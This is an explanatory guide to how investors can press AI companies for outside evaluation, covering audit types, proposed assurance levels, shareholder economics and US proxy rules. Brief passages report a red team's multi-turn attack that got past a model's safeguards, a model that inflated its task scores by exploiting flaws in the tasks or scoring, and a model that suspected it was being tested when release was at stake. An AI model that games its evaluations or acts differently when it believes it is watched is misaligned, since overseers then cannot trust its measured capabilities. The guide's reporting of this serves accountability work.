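# How Investors Can Press Companies for External Evaluation of Their AI

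## External AI evaluation and the investors who ask about it

An external evaluation of AI is an assessment of an AI system, or of the company behind it, by people outside that company. Some take a couple of weeks and cover a single model, while others take months and cover how the company secures its computers, decides on releases and handles accidents. Investors ask about these evaluations because they can rarely check a company's safety claims themselves. The evidence is technical, and companies keep much of it confidential, sometimes for good reason. An investor can ask in a private meeting, in a shareholder proposal (a request that shareholders vote on at the company's annual meeting) or in negotiations before investing.

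Some of the companies that investors ask about external evaluation are frontier AI developers, which build models at or near the limit of current capability. Far more only use models built by others. Either kind can truthfully say it has had an external evaluation, whether the work was cursory or thorough, so the investor has to find out what the company means by the term.

### What the company may mean by an evaluation

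Most leading developers test their own models before release. Their staff have access, time and computing power that outsiders lack, but they work for a company that wants to release the model. A common complaint is that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury, who headed the organisation Humane Intelligence, put it in a keynote summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Listed companies commonly also have an internal audit team, which reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out how AI developers might copy this arrangement. An investor who hears only that a company tests its models learns very little. An internal audit is more reassuring, but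 it involves outsiders only if the company has contracted the work out.

A company that hires an outside auditor may still not get an independent audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a convention in which a company carries out a first-party audit on its own products, a customer or other contractual partner carries out a second-party audit, and an "ostensibly independent" body carries out a third-party audit. The word "ostensibly" is deliberate, because people disagree about whether a consultant whom the company picks and pays is a third party, or even external. The paper's cautionary example is HireVue, a maker of hiring software that was audited by the consultancy ORCAA and released the audit itself.

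In red-teaming, a company pays outsiders to make its system fail, for instance by coaxing a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes red-teaming as a stress test of particular safeguards, separate from the company's other outside assessments. What the red team finds depends on its skill and budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a single attack pattern that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They used custom software to sustain the attack over many turns of conversation. A less patient team might have found nothing. If a company says only that it had a red team, an investor learns only that someone attacked the system. A list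 of the failures found and the repairs made would be much more useful, and a clean result means little unless the investor also knows the red team's budget.

Model tests by specialist evaluators measure what a system can do, or what it tends to do. A few groups run many of the best-known ones: METR on how long a task a model can finish by itself, Apollo Research on deception, SecureBio on biology, and Irregular on hacking. Scores depend heavily on the set-up. OpenAI reports that in one of the UK institute's hacking tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out the successes the model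 had obtained by exploiting flaws in the task or the scoring. Apollo had a different problem with GPT-5.5, whose written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 52% of the samples where high scores seemed likely to block its release, though it did not underperform on purpose in them.

An investor who hears "yes, METR tested it" learns that a competent outsider examined one version of one model under one set of conditions, but not what the outsider found or whether it may discuss the findings. OpenAI's sample contract terms require evaluators to get its written approval before publishing, and the company says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It also offers to pay all evaluators, whatever the result. Some outside assessments involve no independent testing. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its own methods and results because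 few of them had the resources to repeat the experiments. The review changed the final procedure, but it did not give investors a second measurement of the model.

A shareholder who asks whether a company's AI model has been externally evaluated can get an honest "yes" and still learn nothing about how safe the model is. In August 2026, for example, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes AI audits, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google DeepMind (2026) called the method double-blind, meaning that Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The test was a technical advance, but according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google its findings in confidence, and nobody published a safety score.

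An AI audit goes further than a model test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as outsiders using deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper recommends that auditors look at the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can mislead about the rest. It calls this an abstraction error. For example, auditors may examine the flagship product while a riskier model runs inside the company. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may comply once engineers build it into software that acts over many steps. A company may also guard its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed to thieves, who could then run the model without any of its safeguards.

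Whole-company audits remain rare, although Illinois has become the first US state to require frontier developers to have one every year, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The closest equivalent across several companies may be METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* separately lists the organisation's risk assessment exercises, its reviews of developers' own risk assessments and its model evaluations. A company could cite any of these as "METR evaluated us", so the evaluator's name alone does not identify the kind of work done.

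Companies outside the AI industry are most likely to offer certification as their form of external evaluation. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and records through which an organisation controls its use of AI. According to the certifier DQS, an accredited body carries out a two-stage audit, issues a certificate and returns for periodic checks. A companion standard, summarised in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), sets requirements for the certifiers. ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on organisational practices and processes, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, whereas product-safety law such as the EU's AI Act concerns individual systems. The company defines which of its AI systems the certificate covers. BSI, another certifier, cautions that the standard does not guarantee compliance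 with any single regulation.

An investor who hears "we are certified" learns that the company has procedures and that an outsider has checked them. The investor can then usefully ask for the scope statement. For frontier developers, the certificate adds less than it might seem to. Gomez and colleagues looked at model tests together with ISO and SOC 2 reports (SOC 2 is an accountants' scheme for checking data controls) and found little evidence that outside assurance covered company-wide governance or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks.

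### The four AI Assurance Levels

"Audit" can mean anything from a few weeks' work to permanent inspection, so Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Each level indicates how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion, whether it is favorable or unfavorable. A company could in principle pass an AAL-1 audit and fail an AAL-3 audit. The costs below are their estimates, given "with very high uncertainty".

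| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its ordinary interface, its written reasoning, its behaviour with some filters off; a few internal documents and key staff | Most of what the company states | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's inner workings; unredacted safety documents; samples of training and testing logs; past incidents; staff in several departments | That the samples represent the rest, and that the company is not actively deceiving | $1 million or more |
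| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, weights and training data; live monitoring; any process, decision or relevant employee | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

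An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor would catch dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork, but would miss a model the company never mentioned. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, ask staff how decisions are made in practice, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. These checks are enough to expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but a company determined to mislead its auditors could probably still do so. AAL-3 and AAL-4 exist mainly to prevent this.

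The paper calls AAL-1 "the peak of current practices" because of the access evaluators had at the end of 2025. Most had the same access as any customer. A few had early access, usually for no more than a few weeks. The deepest known arrangements with private evaluators, according to the paper, consisted of testing through the interface, a limited set of internal documents, the model's written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, private assurances from the company and one staff interview. The paper counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Fortune (2026), reporting on the launch, likewise compared Level 1 with the outside evaluations that AI companies already used.

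AAL-1 was therefore the best level available and well above the norm. The paper proposed it as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. According to the paper, AAL-2 could be ready by early to mid-2026 if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets. METR began its four-company pilot a month after the paper was published, so the paper's assessment of current practice may no longer hold at the end of 2026.

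AAL-3 and AAL-4 are harder because they require what the paper calls completeness, meaning the auditor must be confident that nobody has left out anything important. An employee can switch off a safety feature in moments or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. To rule out a secret training run, auditors need a trustworthy account of how the company used its computing power, and the methods for producing one are immature. They also need continuous monitoring, and deep access that does not create a new route for theft. New institutions are needed too. At AAL-3, somebody other than the audited company must pay the auditor, and an oversight body must read the unredacted reports. The paper's guesses were early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, both uncertain and both conditional on large investments starting soon.

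The double-blind test of Gemini was respectable for a first pilot, but it fell short of what an AAL-4 audit would require. MINT Research reports that the test used one small model on one graphics processor, that the evaluators could not inspect all of the code, and that Google's own services signed and checked the electronic proof of what had run. An AAL-4 auditor would need such proofs to hold across a company's entire infrastructure, even if the company were trying to cheat.

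The scale is a proposal, as are the accreditation scheme and the oversight body that would police it. The scale's lead author, Miles Brundage, directs AVERI, which campaigns for audits of this kind. An investor who hears a company claim "AAL-2" should ask the auditor to list the access it had and the assumptions it made.

### Developers and deployers

Brundage and colleagues wrote their scale for frontier developers, which they define as companies that train frontier models from scratch or significantly extend what those models can do. A deployer, such as a bank that licenses a model to help assess loans, makes an AI system available to its own staff or customers and need not have trained anything. Google is both a frontier developer and a deployer. A deployer can also become a frontier developer without much notice if it adds enough training or new tools to somebody else's frontier model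 to significantly extend the model's abilities.

The useful questions for a developer are about things only it controls: what its models can do before it adds safeguards, how it uses unreleased models internally, how well it protects the weights, and who can stop a release. A deployer usually cannot answer those questions, and an investor who asks them anyway will receive the supplier's marketing material. The deployer can say which model it uses, what outside evidence it has about that model, and whether anyone independent has tested the finished system on the actual job, with its own data and staff. It should also know what happens when the supplier changes the model, since a new version or even a changed filter can make an earlier test obsolete.

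The two sets of answers depend on each other. The paper argues that an audit of a deployer is fully credible only if someone has also audited the frontier model the deployer uses. Auditing the model isn't enough either, because a well-audited model can still assess loans poorly.

### Who the investors are and what each can do

Brundage and colleagues mention investors mostly as one of several audiences for audit results. But how an investor can respond to a weak answer from a company depends on what the investor owns and how it acquired it.

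An index fund buys every company in a market index, roughly in proportion to size. It cannot sell a company's shares just because it dislikes the company's answer about external evaluation, so it influences companies by voting and by meeting with management and directors. The fund's managers normally cast its votes, which can be a large block, on behalf of the millions of savers whose money it is. An active manager chooses its holdings, so it can ask about external evaluation before buying, buy less, or sell. Executives tend to make time for a large holder who might leave, but one investor selling rarely affects a very large company much, because another buys the shares.

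Pension funds invest over decades for future retirees, and many own shares directly and vote them. They also hire outside managers, whom they can influence less visibly by writing expectations about AI into the manager's contract or by moving their money if the manager ignores them. Faith-based shareholders, such as religious orders and church pension boards, usually own too little to sway a vote alone, so they recruit larger funds to support the shareholder proposals they file. The term "activist" can refer to an advocacy group or individual with a small holding, who works in much the same way as the religious orders. It can also refer to a hedge fund that buys a sizeable stake and threatens to replace directors, nearly always over money rather than safety.

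Venture funds buy newly issued shares in private companies and can bargain over the terms. Before they pay, they can ask to read an evaluation report, demand regular information, or negotiate a board seat. Their leverage is greatest just before the deal closes and drops sharply afterwards. They may have little leverage even before closing if investors are offering the AI company more money than it wants.

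Strategic partners invest partly for business reasons. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, while also supplying computing power to those companies. A cloud company can write testing requirements into a supply contract, or refuse to offer a model to its customers until it has seen the test results. It is probably better able than any other investor to understand those results. But its interests differ from an ordinary shareholder's, because it earns money when the developer trains larger models and sells more of them, and it may have a competing model.

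Lenders have no vote, but they can make an external evaluation a condition of a loan, require the borrower to report serious incidents, or charge more when the borrower's answers are poor. A bank that negotiates directly with a borrower has much more influence over the terms than someone who buys its bonds on terms already fixed. Once the terms are set, the lender's next real opportunity comes when the borrower needs to refinance or asks for a waiver.

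These positions also affect how much of an evaluation each investor may read. Brundage and colleagues would send the full audit report to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators, and give the public a standardised summary. A venture fund partner on the board could then read findings that an index fund with a far larger holding would not see, though a director's duty of confidentiality may limit what the partner can tell the fund.

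## Economic theory: why investors would want outside evaluation, and where their interest stops

Investors who buy shares in an AI company know far less about its safety than its managers do. Economists call this information asymmetry, and it can ruin a market through adverse selection, even when most sellers are honest. George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons" explained how, using the example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a lemon offer a price based on average quality. Owners of sound cars think that price is too low and withdraw, so the cars left for sale are worse on average and the price drops again.

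AI developers could end up in a similar position. Suppose a careful developer is worth $100 billion and a careless one $80 billion, because the careless one is more likely to have an expensive accident. Both publish a safety policy and say they test thoroughly. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay about $90 billion for either, so the careful developer gets no credit for its spending on safety when it sells shares. Brundage and colleagues warn of this problem, noting that less cautious companies can "make similar claims at lower expense". A credible audit solves it if only the careful developer can pass. Once a few developers have published results, investors will also start to wonder about those that have published nothing.

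The audit has to be one that careless companies fail. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reports a user study that simulated a market of good and bad AI systems and varied how much participants learned about each system before choosing. It argues that even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption if the low-accuracy labels reliably flag the bad systems. The participants were choosing tools rather than shares, but the same condition applies to investors.

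Not every investor wants the truth to come out, either. Someone about to buy shares or planning to hold them for thirty years does. But a shareholder who plans to sell stock in the careless developer next month is better off if buyers don't find out before then.

### What a single investor counts

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, treat auditing as one of four ways in which markets can govern AI, alongside insurance, purchasing standards and investors' own checks. They describe what an AI investment is worth to an investor with a short formula:

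RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

X is the investment's uncertain financial result. E(X), the expected value, is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. σ(X), the standard deviation, measures how widely the results spread around that average. λ, the investor's risk aversion, is how much return the investor would give up to avoid one unit of standard deviation. RAV, the risk-adjusted value, is the certain sum the investor would accept in place of X. With an expected value of $100 million, a standard deviation of $60 million and a λ of 0.5, the investment is worth $70 million to the investor. An audit that reduced the standard deviation to $40 million without changing the expected value would raise that to $80 million.

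Tomei and colleagues also let ignorance change λ:

λ(I) = λ₀ · e^(s·I)

Here I is the degree of information asymmetry, λ₀ is the investor's risk aversion when fully informed, and s sets how strongly the investor reacts to knowing less. Ignorance makes investors wary if s is positive and bold if it is negative. The paper plots s at 0.5 and −0.5. At those values, with I set to 1, the $70 million investment above would look worth about $51 million to the wary investor and $82 million to the bold one. The paper suggests that λ is low during AI hype cycles, which is a problem for the theory of investor demand because bold investors have the most to learn from an audit but are the least likely to ask for one.

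The formula leaves out harm to third parties because X counts only money that reaches the investor. Economists call such harm an externality, and Tomei and colleagues note that E(X) excludes externalities unless somebody deliberately adds them. If criminals use a chatbot to empty a stranger's bank account, the stranger's loss affects X only if it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or lost customers for the company.

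Companies sometimes do bear much of the cost of the harm they cause. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, according to the same paper, BP paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and settlements, and its market value fell by $105 billion. But it was clear whose well had leaked. Tracing a fraud or a cyberattack to a particular AI model, and then holding its developer liable, is likely to be much harder.

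An invented example shows how large the gap can be. A developer can buy a $20 million audit that would cut by one percentage point the chance of a serious incident. The incident would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $20 billion. One percent of $1 billion is $10 million, so the company would be paying $20 million to gain $10 million, and it refuses. For the world as a whole, the expected gain is 1% of $21 billion, or $210 million, so the refusal leaves the world $190 million worse off. (These sums use averages only. A company that especially feared rare disasters would pay more.)

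### Selling shares or speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving a failing organisation (exit) from staying and trying to change it (voice). For a shareholder who disagrees with the refusal, exit means selling, while voice means voting and engagement, the dialogue in which an investor asks a company to disclose or change something.

Selling puts pressure on a company mainly through its share price. A lower price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money, but it also attracts buyers who don't care about safety. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2020), in *Exit vs. Voice*, modelled this with pollution as the harm. In their model, if 10% of investors sell, fewer than 10% of companies clean up. If investors sell only when it is worthwhile for them personally, then at realistic levels of concern for others, nobody sells unless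 the pollution is extremely harmful.

Voting works better. Investors in the model vote as if their own vote will decide the matter, so each weighs the benefit to society against the loss on their own shares. For a small, diversified shareholder, that loss is almost nothing. Suppose the developer in the example is worth $500 billion and the audit costs it $10 million more than it saves. A person with $10,000 of the shares would lose 20 cents, and would vote for the audit if they cared even slightly about other people. A founder with 20% of the company would lose $2 million, and would have to care much more to vote the same way. Broccardo and colleagues argue that small shareholders have the best incentives of anyone on social questions, although corporate law tends to treat them as uninformed meddlers.

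In its published version, *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) finds that voting reaches the best outcome for society if a majority of investors are even slightly socially responsible. If most are purely selfish, selling shares works better, though neither generally reaches the best outcome. Voting achieves little where one person holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Facebook.

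### Who pays for the asking

Using voice takes work, because somebody has to learn what a serious audit involves, meet the company and perhaps recruit other shareholders. If the effort succeeds, every owner gains in proportion to their shares, including those who did nothing. Each therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to act, which economists call the free-rider problem. A religious order that owned 0.001% of everything would gain only $1,900 from the audit in the example, which would barely cover the cost of travelling to meet the company.

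Large funds gain much more, but their managers keep little of the gain. *The Agency Problems of Institutional Investors* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Hirst, 2017) starts with an investor who manages their own money. That investor should spend money on stewardship, the use of an owner's rights, whenever it costs less than the resulting rise in the value of the holding. With $1 billion invested, a rise of 0.1% justifies spending up to $1 million. A fund manager, however, pays for stewardship out of fee income and collects only a small percentage of the assets each year. At the end of 2015, US share index funds charged 0.12% on average and actively managed ones 0.79%. An index manager who made clients $1 million richer would therefore earn about $1,200 more a year. Rival managers whose funds held the same shares would also earn more in fees, without spending anything.

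Free riding is less of a problem with voting, since the fund has to vote anyway and supporting a proposal need take no more work than opposing it. Large funds can therefore be expected to back other people's requests for an audit more readily than they start their own. Ownership is also concentrated enough for a few funds to share the work. In 2016, the five biggest institutions together held an average of 20.8% of the shares in the 20 largest US companies without a controlling shareholder. But Bebchuk and colleagues also point out that fund managers want business from the companies they oversee, which gives them a reason to side with management.

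### The universal owner

In the argument so far, the only shareholders with a reason to overrule the developer's refusal are those who care about strangers. That is a weak basis for a pension fund's policy. Gosling (2024) explains in *Universal Owners and Climate Change* that most jurisdictions do not let people who manage others' money sacrifice returns for a social goal without a clear mandate from the money's owners.

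Universal-owner theory offers a purely financial reason instead. A universal owner is an investor so widely diversified that harm one company does to others also falls on its own portfolio. In effect, some of the externality moves back inside X. Here is the same $20 million audit from several points of view:

| Who is deciding | Share of the audit's cost | Expected gain | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
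| The company | $20 million | $10 million | −$10 million |
| An investor with 5% of the company and nothing else | $1 million | $0.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| A universal owner with 5% of everything | $1 million | $10.5 million | +$9.5 million |
| Everyone together | $20 million | $210 million | +$190 million |

The universal owner wants the audit for the sake of its other holdings, even though its shares in the developer lose a little value.

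This motive is decisive only within a range of costs. If the audit costs less than $10 million, the company would want it for its own benefit. But the cost includes staff time and delayed releases as well as the auditor's fee, so a company may still refuse an audit with a low fee. It may also doubt, perhaps rightly, that an audit would cut its risk by a whole percentage point.

Supporters of the theory already apply it to AI. Gosling notes that Jon Lukomnik and James Hawley, two of its main proponents, list AI among the risks to whole markets, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. *How Many AI Regulators Has the Pope?* (Friedman, 2026) proposes that sovereign wealth funds, public pension funds and endowments make their capital conditional on AI oversight standards, including independent safety audits for companies in high-risk fields. Friedman puts their combined assets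 at more than $75 trillion, about 70% of world GDP. Because GDP measures one year's output, that percentage is not the funds' share of the world's companies.

### Where the interest stops

Many shareholders are not universal owners. Index funds, the most obvious candidates, held 18% of the US stock market at the end of 2023, according to the Cato Institute. Even they own much less than the whole economy. Kahan and Rock (2022), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, point out that these investors mostly hold listed companies, and that they do not bear harm that falls on individuals or that businesses pass on to customers through higher prices. The argument can still hold when an owner bears only a small share of the outside harm. In the example, the owner breaks even if 5% of that harm falls on companies in its portfolio.

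Investors also care less about the distant future than society should. Tallarita (2021), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, considers a fund that owns 1% of the economy and could prevent $1 trillion of climate damage in 2150. The fund would pay up to $777 million today at a 2% annual discount rate, which is suited to society, but only $1.6 million at the 7% typical of private investors. This objection is much weaker for AI if the incidents are years away rather than a century. For an incident ten years off, a 7% rate cuts the universal owner's $10.5 million to about $5.3 million, still well above its $1 million share of the cost.

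Fund managers' pay is a more serious problem. Clients compare a manager with rival managers, and an audit that protects the whole market also raises the value of the rivals' funds. An active manager with an unusually large stake in the developer could even fall behind by supporting the audit. An index manager charging 0.12% would earn about $11,400 a year from the $9.5 million gain, less than one specialist's salary.

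One reply is that a pension fund has to pay pensions out of its actual returns, however its managers rank. Federated Hermes' *Stewardship 2026 Outlook* (2025) likewise says that absolute returns matter to universal owners. Gosling places the motive with asset owners such as pension funds, which can write it into their managers' instructions. Kahan and Rock argue that a very large manager's small fees still add up, giving it more reason to act than an undiversified shareholder has. Voting records cast some doubt on this, however. *Do Universal Owners Vote to Curb Negative Corporate Externalities?* (2019) found that universal owners supported proposals on negative externalities less often than otherwise similar fund families did.

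Owners may also prefer speed. If the audit delayed a product and cost the developer $300 million in profit, the universal owner's share of that loss would be $15 million, and it would oppose the audit. But if a rival developer picks up the lost sales, the owner recovers much of its loss through its shares in the rival. If rivals in the portfolio captured 80% of the profit, the owner's loss would shrink to $3 million and the audit would be worthwhile again. A universal owner gains little when one of its companies beats another, so it should want all of them to be audited at the same time.

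This reply works only if the rivals are in the portfolio and are reasonably careful. Kahan and Rock illustrate this with an estimate by the legal scholar Madison Condon, in which BlackRock forces ExxonMobil and Chevron to cut emissions by 40%. BlackRock loses $6.3 billion on those shares and avoids $9.7 billion of climate damage elsewhere. If other oil producers expanded enough to undo just over a third of that benefit, BlackRock would gain nothing. In the audit example, rivals would have to undo about 90% of the benefit, but the weaknesses compound. If only a tenth of the outside harm falls on companies the owner holds, its gain drops to $1.5 million, and rivals would erase that gain by undoing only a third of the benefit. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, also doubts that diversified investors would come out ahead once real-world frictions are counted.

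Company law is another obstacle. Directors owe their duties to their company, and shareholders' gains on other investments do not normally justify a decision that harms it. Kahan and Rock therefore expect universal owners to present their requests as good for the company, and to succeed mostly with measures that cost it little. An audit fits that description better than a 40% cut in oil production. Investors can also point to benefits for the company that the example leaves out, such as winning cautious customers.

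Brundage and colleagues want market pressure for audits but conclude that "markets alone face limitations". Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, put little emphasis on selling to businesses or even on releasing products. Others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners, and profits may be years away. Brundage and colleagues regard legal requirements for audits as a hedge against weak market forces, though they accept that such requirements could burden companies without making anyone safer. Tomei and colleagues are keener on markets but do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. In the example, society as a whole would gain from any audit that cost less than $210 million, but a universal owner whose companies bear a tenth of the outside harm would support one only if it cost less than $30 million.

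## Legal rules: the ways an investor can put the question to a company

US law gives shareholders no general right to know whether outsiders have evaluated a company's AI, but it gives them several ways to ask, some of which a company cannot ignore. The table shows these roughly in order of escalation for a publicly traded company incorporated in Delaware, as most of the largest US companies are.

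| Route | Who may use it | Cost to the investor | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter or meeting | Anyone | Staff time | Nothing |
| Joint investor letter | Any investors who can agree on a text | Staff time, often weeks of it | Nothing |
| Question at the annual meeting | Shareholders and their representatives | Very little | Hold the meeting, but not answer |
| Shareholder proposal | Holders of $2,000 to $25,000 of shares, depending on how long they have held them | Little, unless the company resists | Print it and hold a vote, or explain why it will not |
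| Vote against a director | Anyone with voting shares | Almost nothing | Report the result; at many companies, consider the director's resignation |
| Public campaign | Anyone | From a few thousand dollars to many millions | Nothing, unless the campaigner nominates directors |
| Demand to inspect books and records | Any shareholder with a proper purpose | Legal fees | Respond within five business days or risk a lawsuit |
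| Lawsuit | A shareholder with a legal claim | Usually the highest, though some lawyers work for a share of the winnings | Defend itself or settle |

Investors often skip steps. Some file a proposal first because it gets them the meeting that a letter did not.

### Letters, meetings and questions at the annual meeting

A letter is most useful when it asks specific questions, such as which system the outside evaluators tested, what access they had and whether the board read their findings. A fund with 3% of the shares can usually get a meeting with a director to discuss the answers, while someone with fifty shares may only receive a link to the company's safety page.

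Small investors can gain influence by signing joint letters with large ones, but the signers could be treated as a group under US securities rules. An investor that acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and investors who act as a group must add their holdings together. The SEC said in 2023 that investors do not become a group merely by exchanging views, meeting management together or jointly filing a non-binding proposal. An agreement on how they will all vote is more likely to make them one.

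Directors can decline to answer a question at the annual meeting, and when the meeting is online, the company's staff often choose which questions to read out. An answer is still useful because it is public. If a chief executive says that independent experts test every model before release, investors can quote the statement later and may be able to sue over it if it was false.

### Two limits on private dialogue

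A company may be unable to show an investor its evaluation even if it wants to. Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000, bars listed US companies from giving material information to selected investors or analysts. Information is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important. If an executive deliberately tells one shareholder something material, the company must tell the public at the same time. If the executive does so unintentionally, the company must publish the information promptly, generally within 24 hours.

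Much of what an investor wants to know about an evaluation falls below that standard. This probably includes the fact that an outside firm spent six weeks on a model and the name of the board committee that received the report. A finding that will delay the company's main product by six months almost certainly meets the standard. Many technical results fall in between because nobody can judge their commercial importance with confidence, and a cautious lawyer will advise the company not to disclose them.

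Regulation FD lets a company share material information privately with people who expressly agree to keep it confidential. But an investor who receives such information generally cannot trade the shares until it is public or out of date. A pension fund that rarely trades might accept this. An active manager usually won't, and an index fund has to trade whenever money flows in or out. Regulation FD does not stop a company from publishing an evaluation to everyone, so an investor whose request is refused because of the rule can ask for a public summary instead. The rule does not cover private companies that have no reporting duties to the SEC, which is one reason a venture fund can read reports that a listed company's shareholders cannot.

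The second limit is on what the investor may say. An investor with more than 5% of a company can normally file a short form, Schedule 13G, if it is not trying to influence control of that company. Otherwise it must file Schedule 13D, which it must update quickly and which must describe its plans and recent trades. An index manager may hold over 5% of hundreds or even thousands of companies, so losing the right to file the short form would be a serious burden.

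In February 2025 the SEC's staff issued guidance on who may use the short form. A fund can explain its views to management, say how they inform its votes, and still use the form. It may lose the short form if it presses management to adopt a specific measure, for instance by making its support for directors conditional on that measure. So a fund can safely say that it thinks AI developers should publish outside evaluations and that it considers this when voting, but it takes a risk if it says the company must commission an audit by March or lose its vote for the chair.

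BlackRock and Vanguard, the two largest index managers, briefly suspended meetings with companies while they worked out what the guidance meant. A fund can still vote against a director, but the guidance stops it from bargaining with that vote beforehand. The investors with the most votes are therefore the least free to tell a company how to win their support, while a religious order with 0.001% of the shares is unaffected.

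### Rule 14a-8, step by step

Shareholders who cannot get an answer in private can ask other shareholders to support the request. SEC Rule 14a-8 requires public companies, but not private ones, to include qualifying proposals in their proxy materials, the documents that let shareholders vote without attending the annual meeting. The SEC adopted the first version of the rule in 1942, and it was still in force at the start of December 2026.

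The SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds Under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020) requires a shareholder to have held at least $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one before submitting a proposal. Shareholders cannot combine their holdings to qualify. Romanek's *The SEC Withdraws Its Shareholder Proposal Rule Proposal* reports that the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of religious investors, challenged the 2020 changes in court and lost.

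The shareholder then writes a request and a supporting argument, which together can be no more than 500 words. The company must receive them at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement, usually by December for a meeting in May or June. Each person may submit only one proposal per meeting, must keep the required shares until the meeting, and must offer the company times to talk between 10 and 30 days after submission.

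The company can print the proposal, usually with its own argument against it, negotiate with the investor, or try to exclude it. To exclude it, the company needs one of the grounds listed in the rule, and procedural errors are a common one. Gibson Dunn, a law firm that handles these exclusions for companies, reports in *Shareholder Proposal Developments During The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) that the substantive grounds companies argued most often in 2026 were "ordinary business" and "substantial implementation", as in the two previous years.

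Under the ordinary-business ground, a company can exclude a proposal about matters so basic to running the business that shareholders cannot sensibly supervise them, unless the proposal focuses on a policy issue significant enough to go beyond day-to-day management. It can also exclude a proposal that micromanages the company, for example by prescribing methods or deadlines in detail. In January 2024, SEC staff refused to let Apple exclude a trade-union federation's request for a report on its use of AI, finding that the request went beyond ordinary business and did not micromanage the company.

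To avoid exclusion, an AI proposal needs to be specific enough that the company can't claim to have substantially implemented it, but not so specific that it micromanages the company. If a shareholder asks a developer to report on "external evaluation of its AI", the company can point to the outside tests it already publishes and argue that it has substantially done what the shareholder wants. If the shareholder instead demands a six-month audit of every unreleased model by a named evaluator, the company can call that micromanagement. A request has a better chance if it asks the board to report on how independent the evaluators are, how much they can see and what they leave untested. It is harder for the company to argue that its past publications satisfy that request, and management can still choose the method of evaluation.

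Many proposals never reach a vote because the shareholder withdraws them in return for a promise from the company. The company avoids a public argument, and the shareholder gets something more definite than a non-binding vote. A deal over external evaluation might commit the company to publish a summary of an outside audit by a certain date. Since the other shareholders never vote on the deal, and may never see it, the shareholder who filed the proposal needs a written agreement on what the auditor will examine and who will choose them. Gibson Dunn counted 46 withdrawals in 2026 (7% of proposals), down from 106 (13%) in 2025. The drop may mean companies felt less need to bargain, although Gibson Dunn warns that a change in procedure makes the two years hard to compare.

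If the proposal goes to a vote, the result is almost always advisory. Even a majority cannot compel the board to hire an auditor. But the level of support affects whether the company can exclude a later proposal on substantially the same subject. It can do so if shareholders have voted on the subject in the past five years, the latest vote was within the past three, and support in that vote was below 5% after one vote in the five-year period, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more. The six AI proposals that went to a vote in 2026 averaged 7.9% support by Gibson Dunn's count, which is above the threshold for a first vote but below the threshold for a second.

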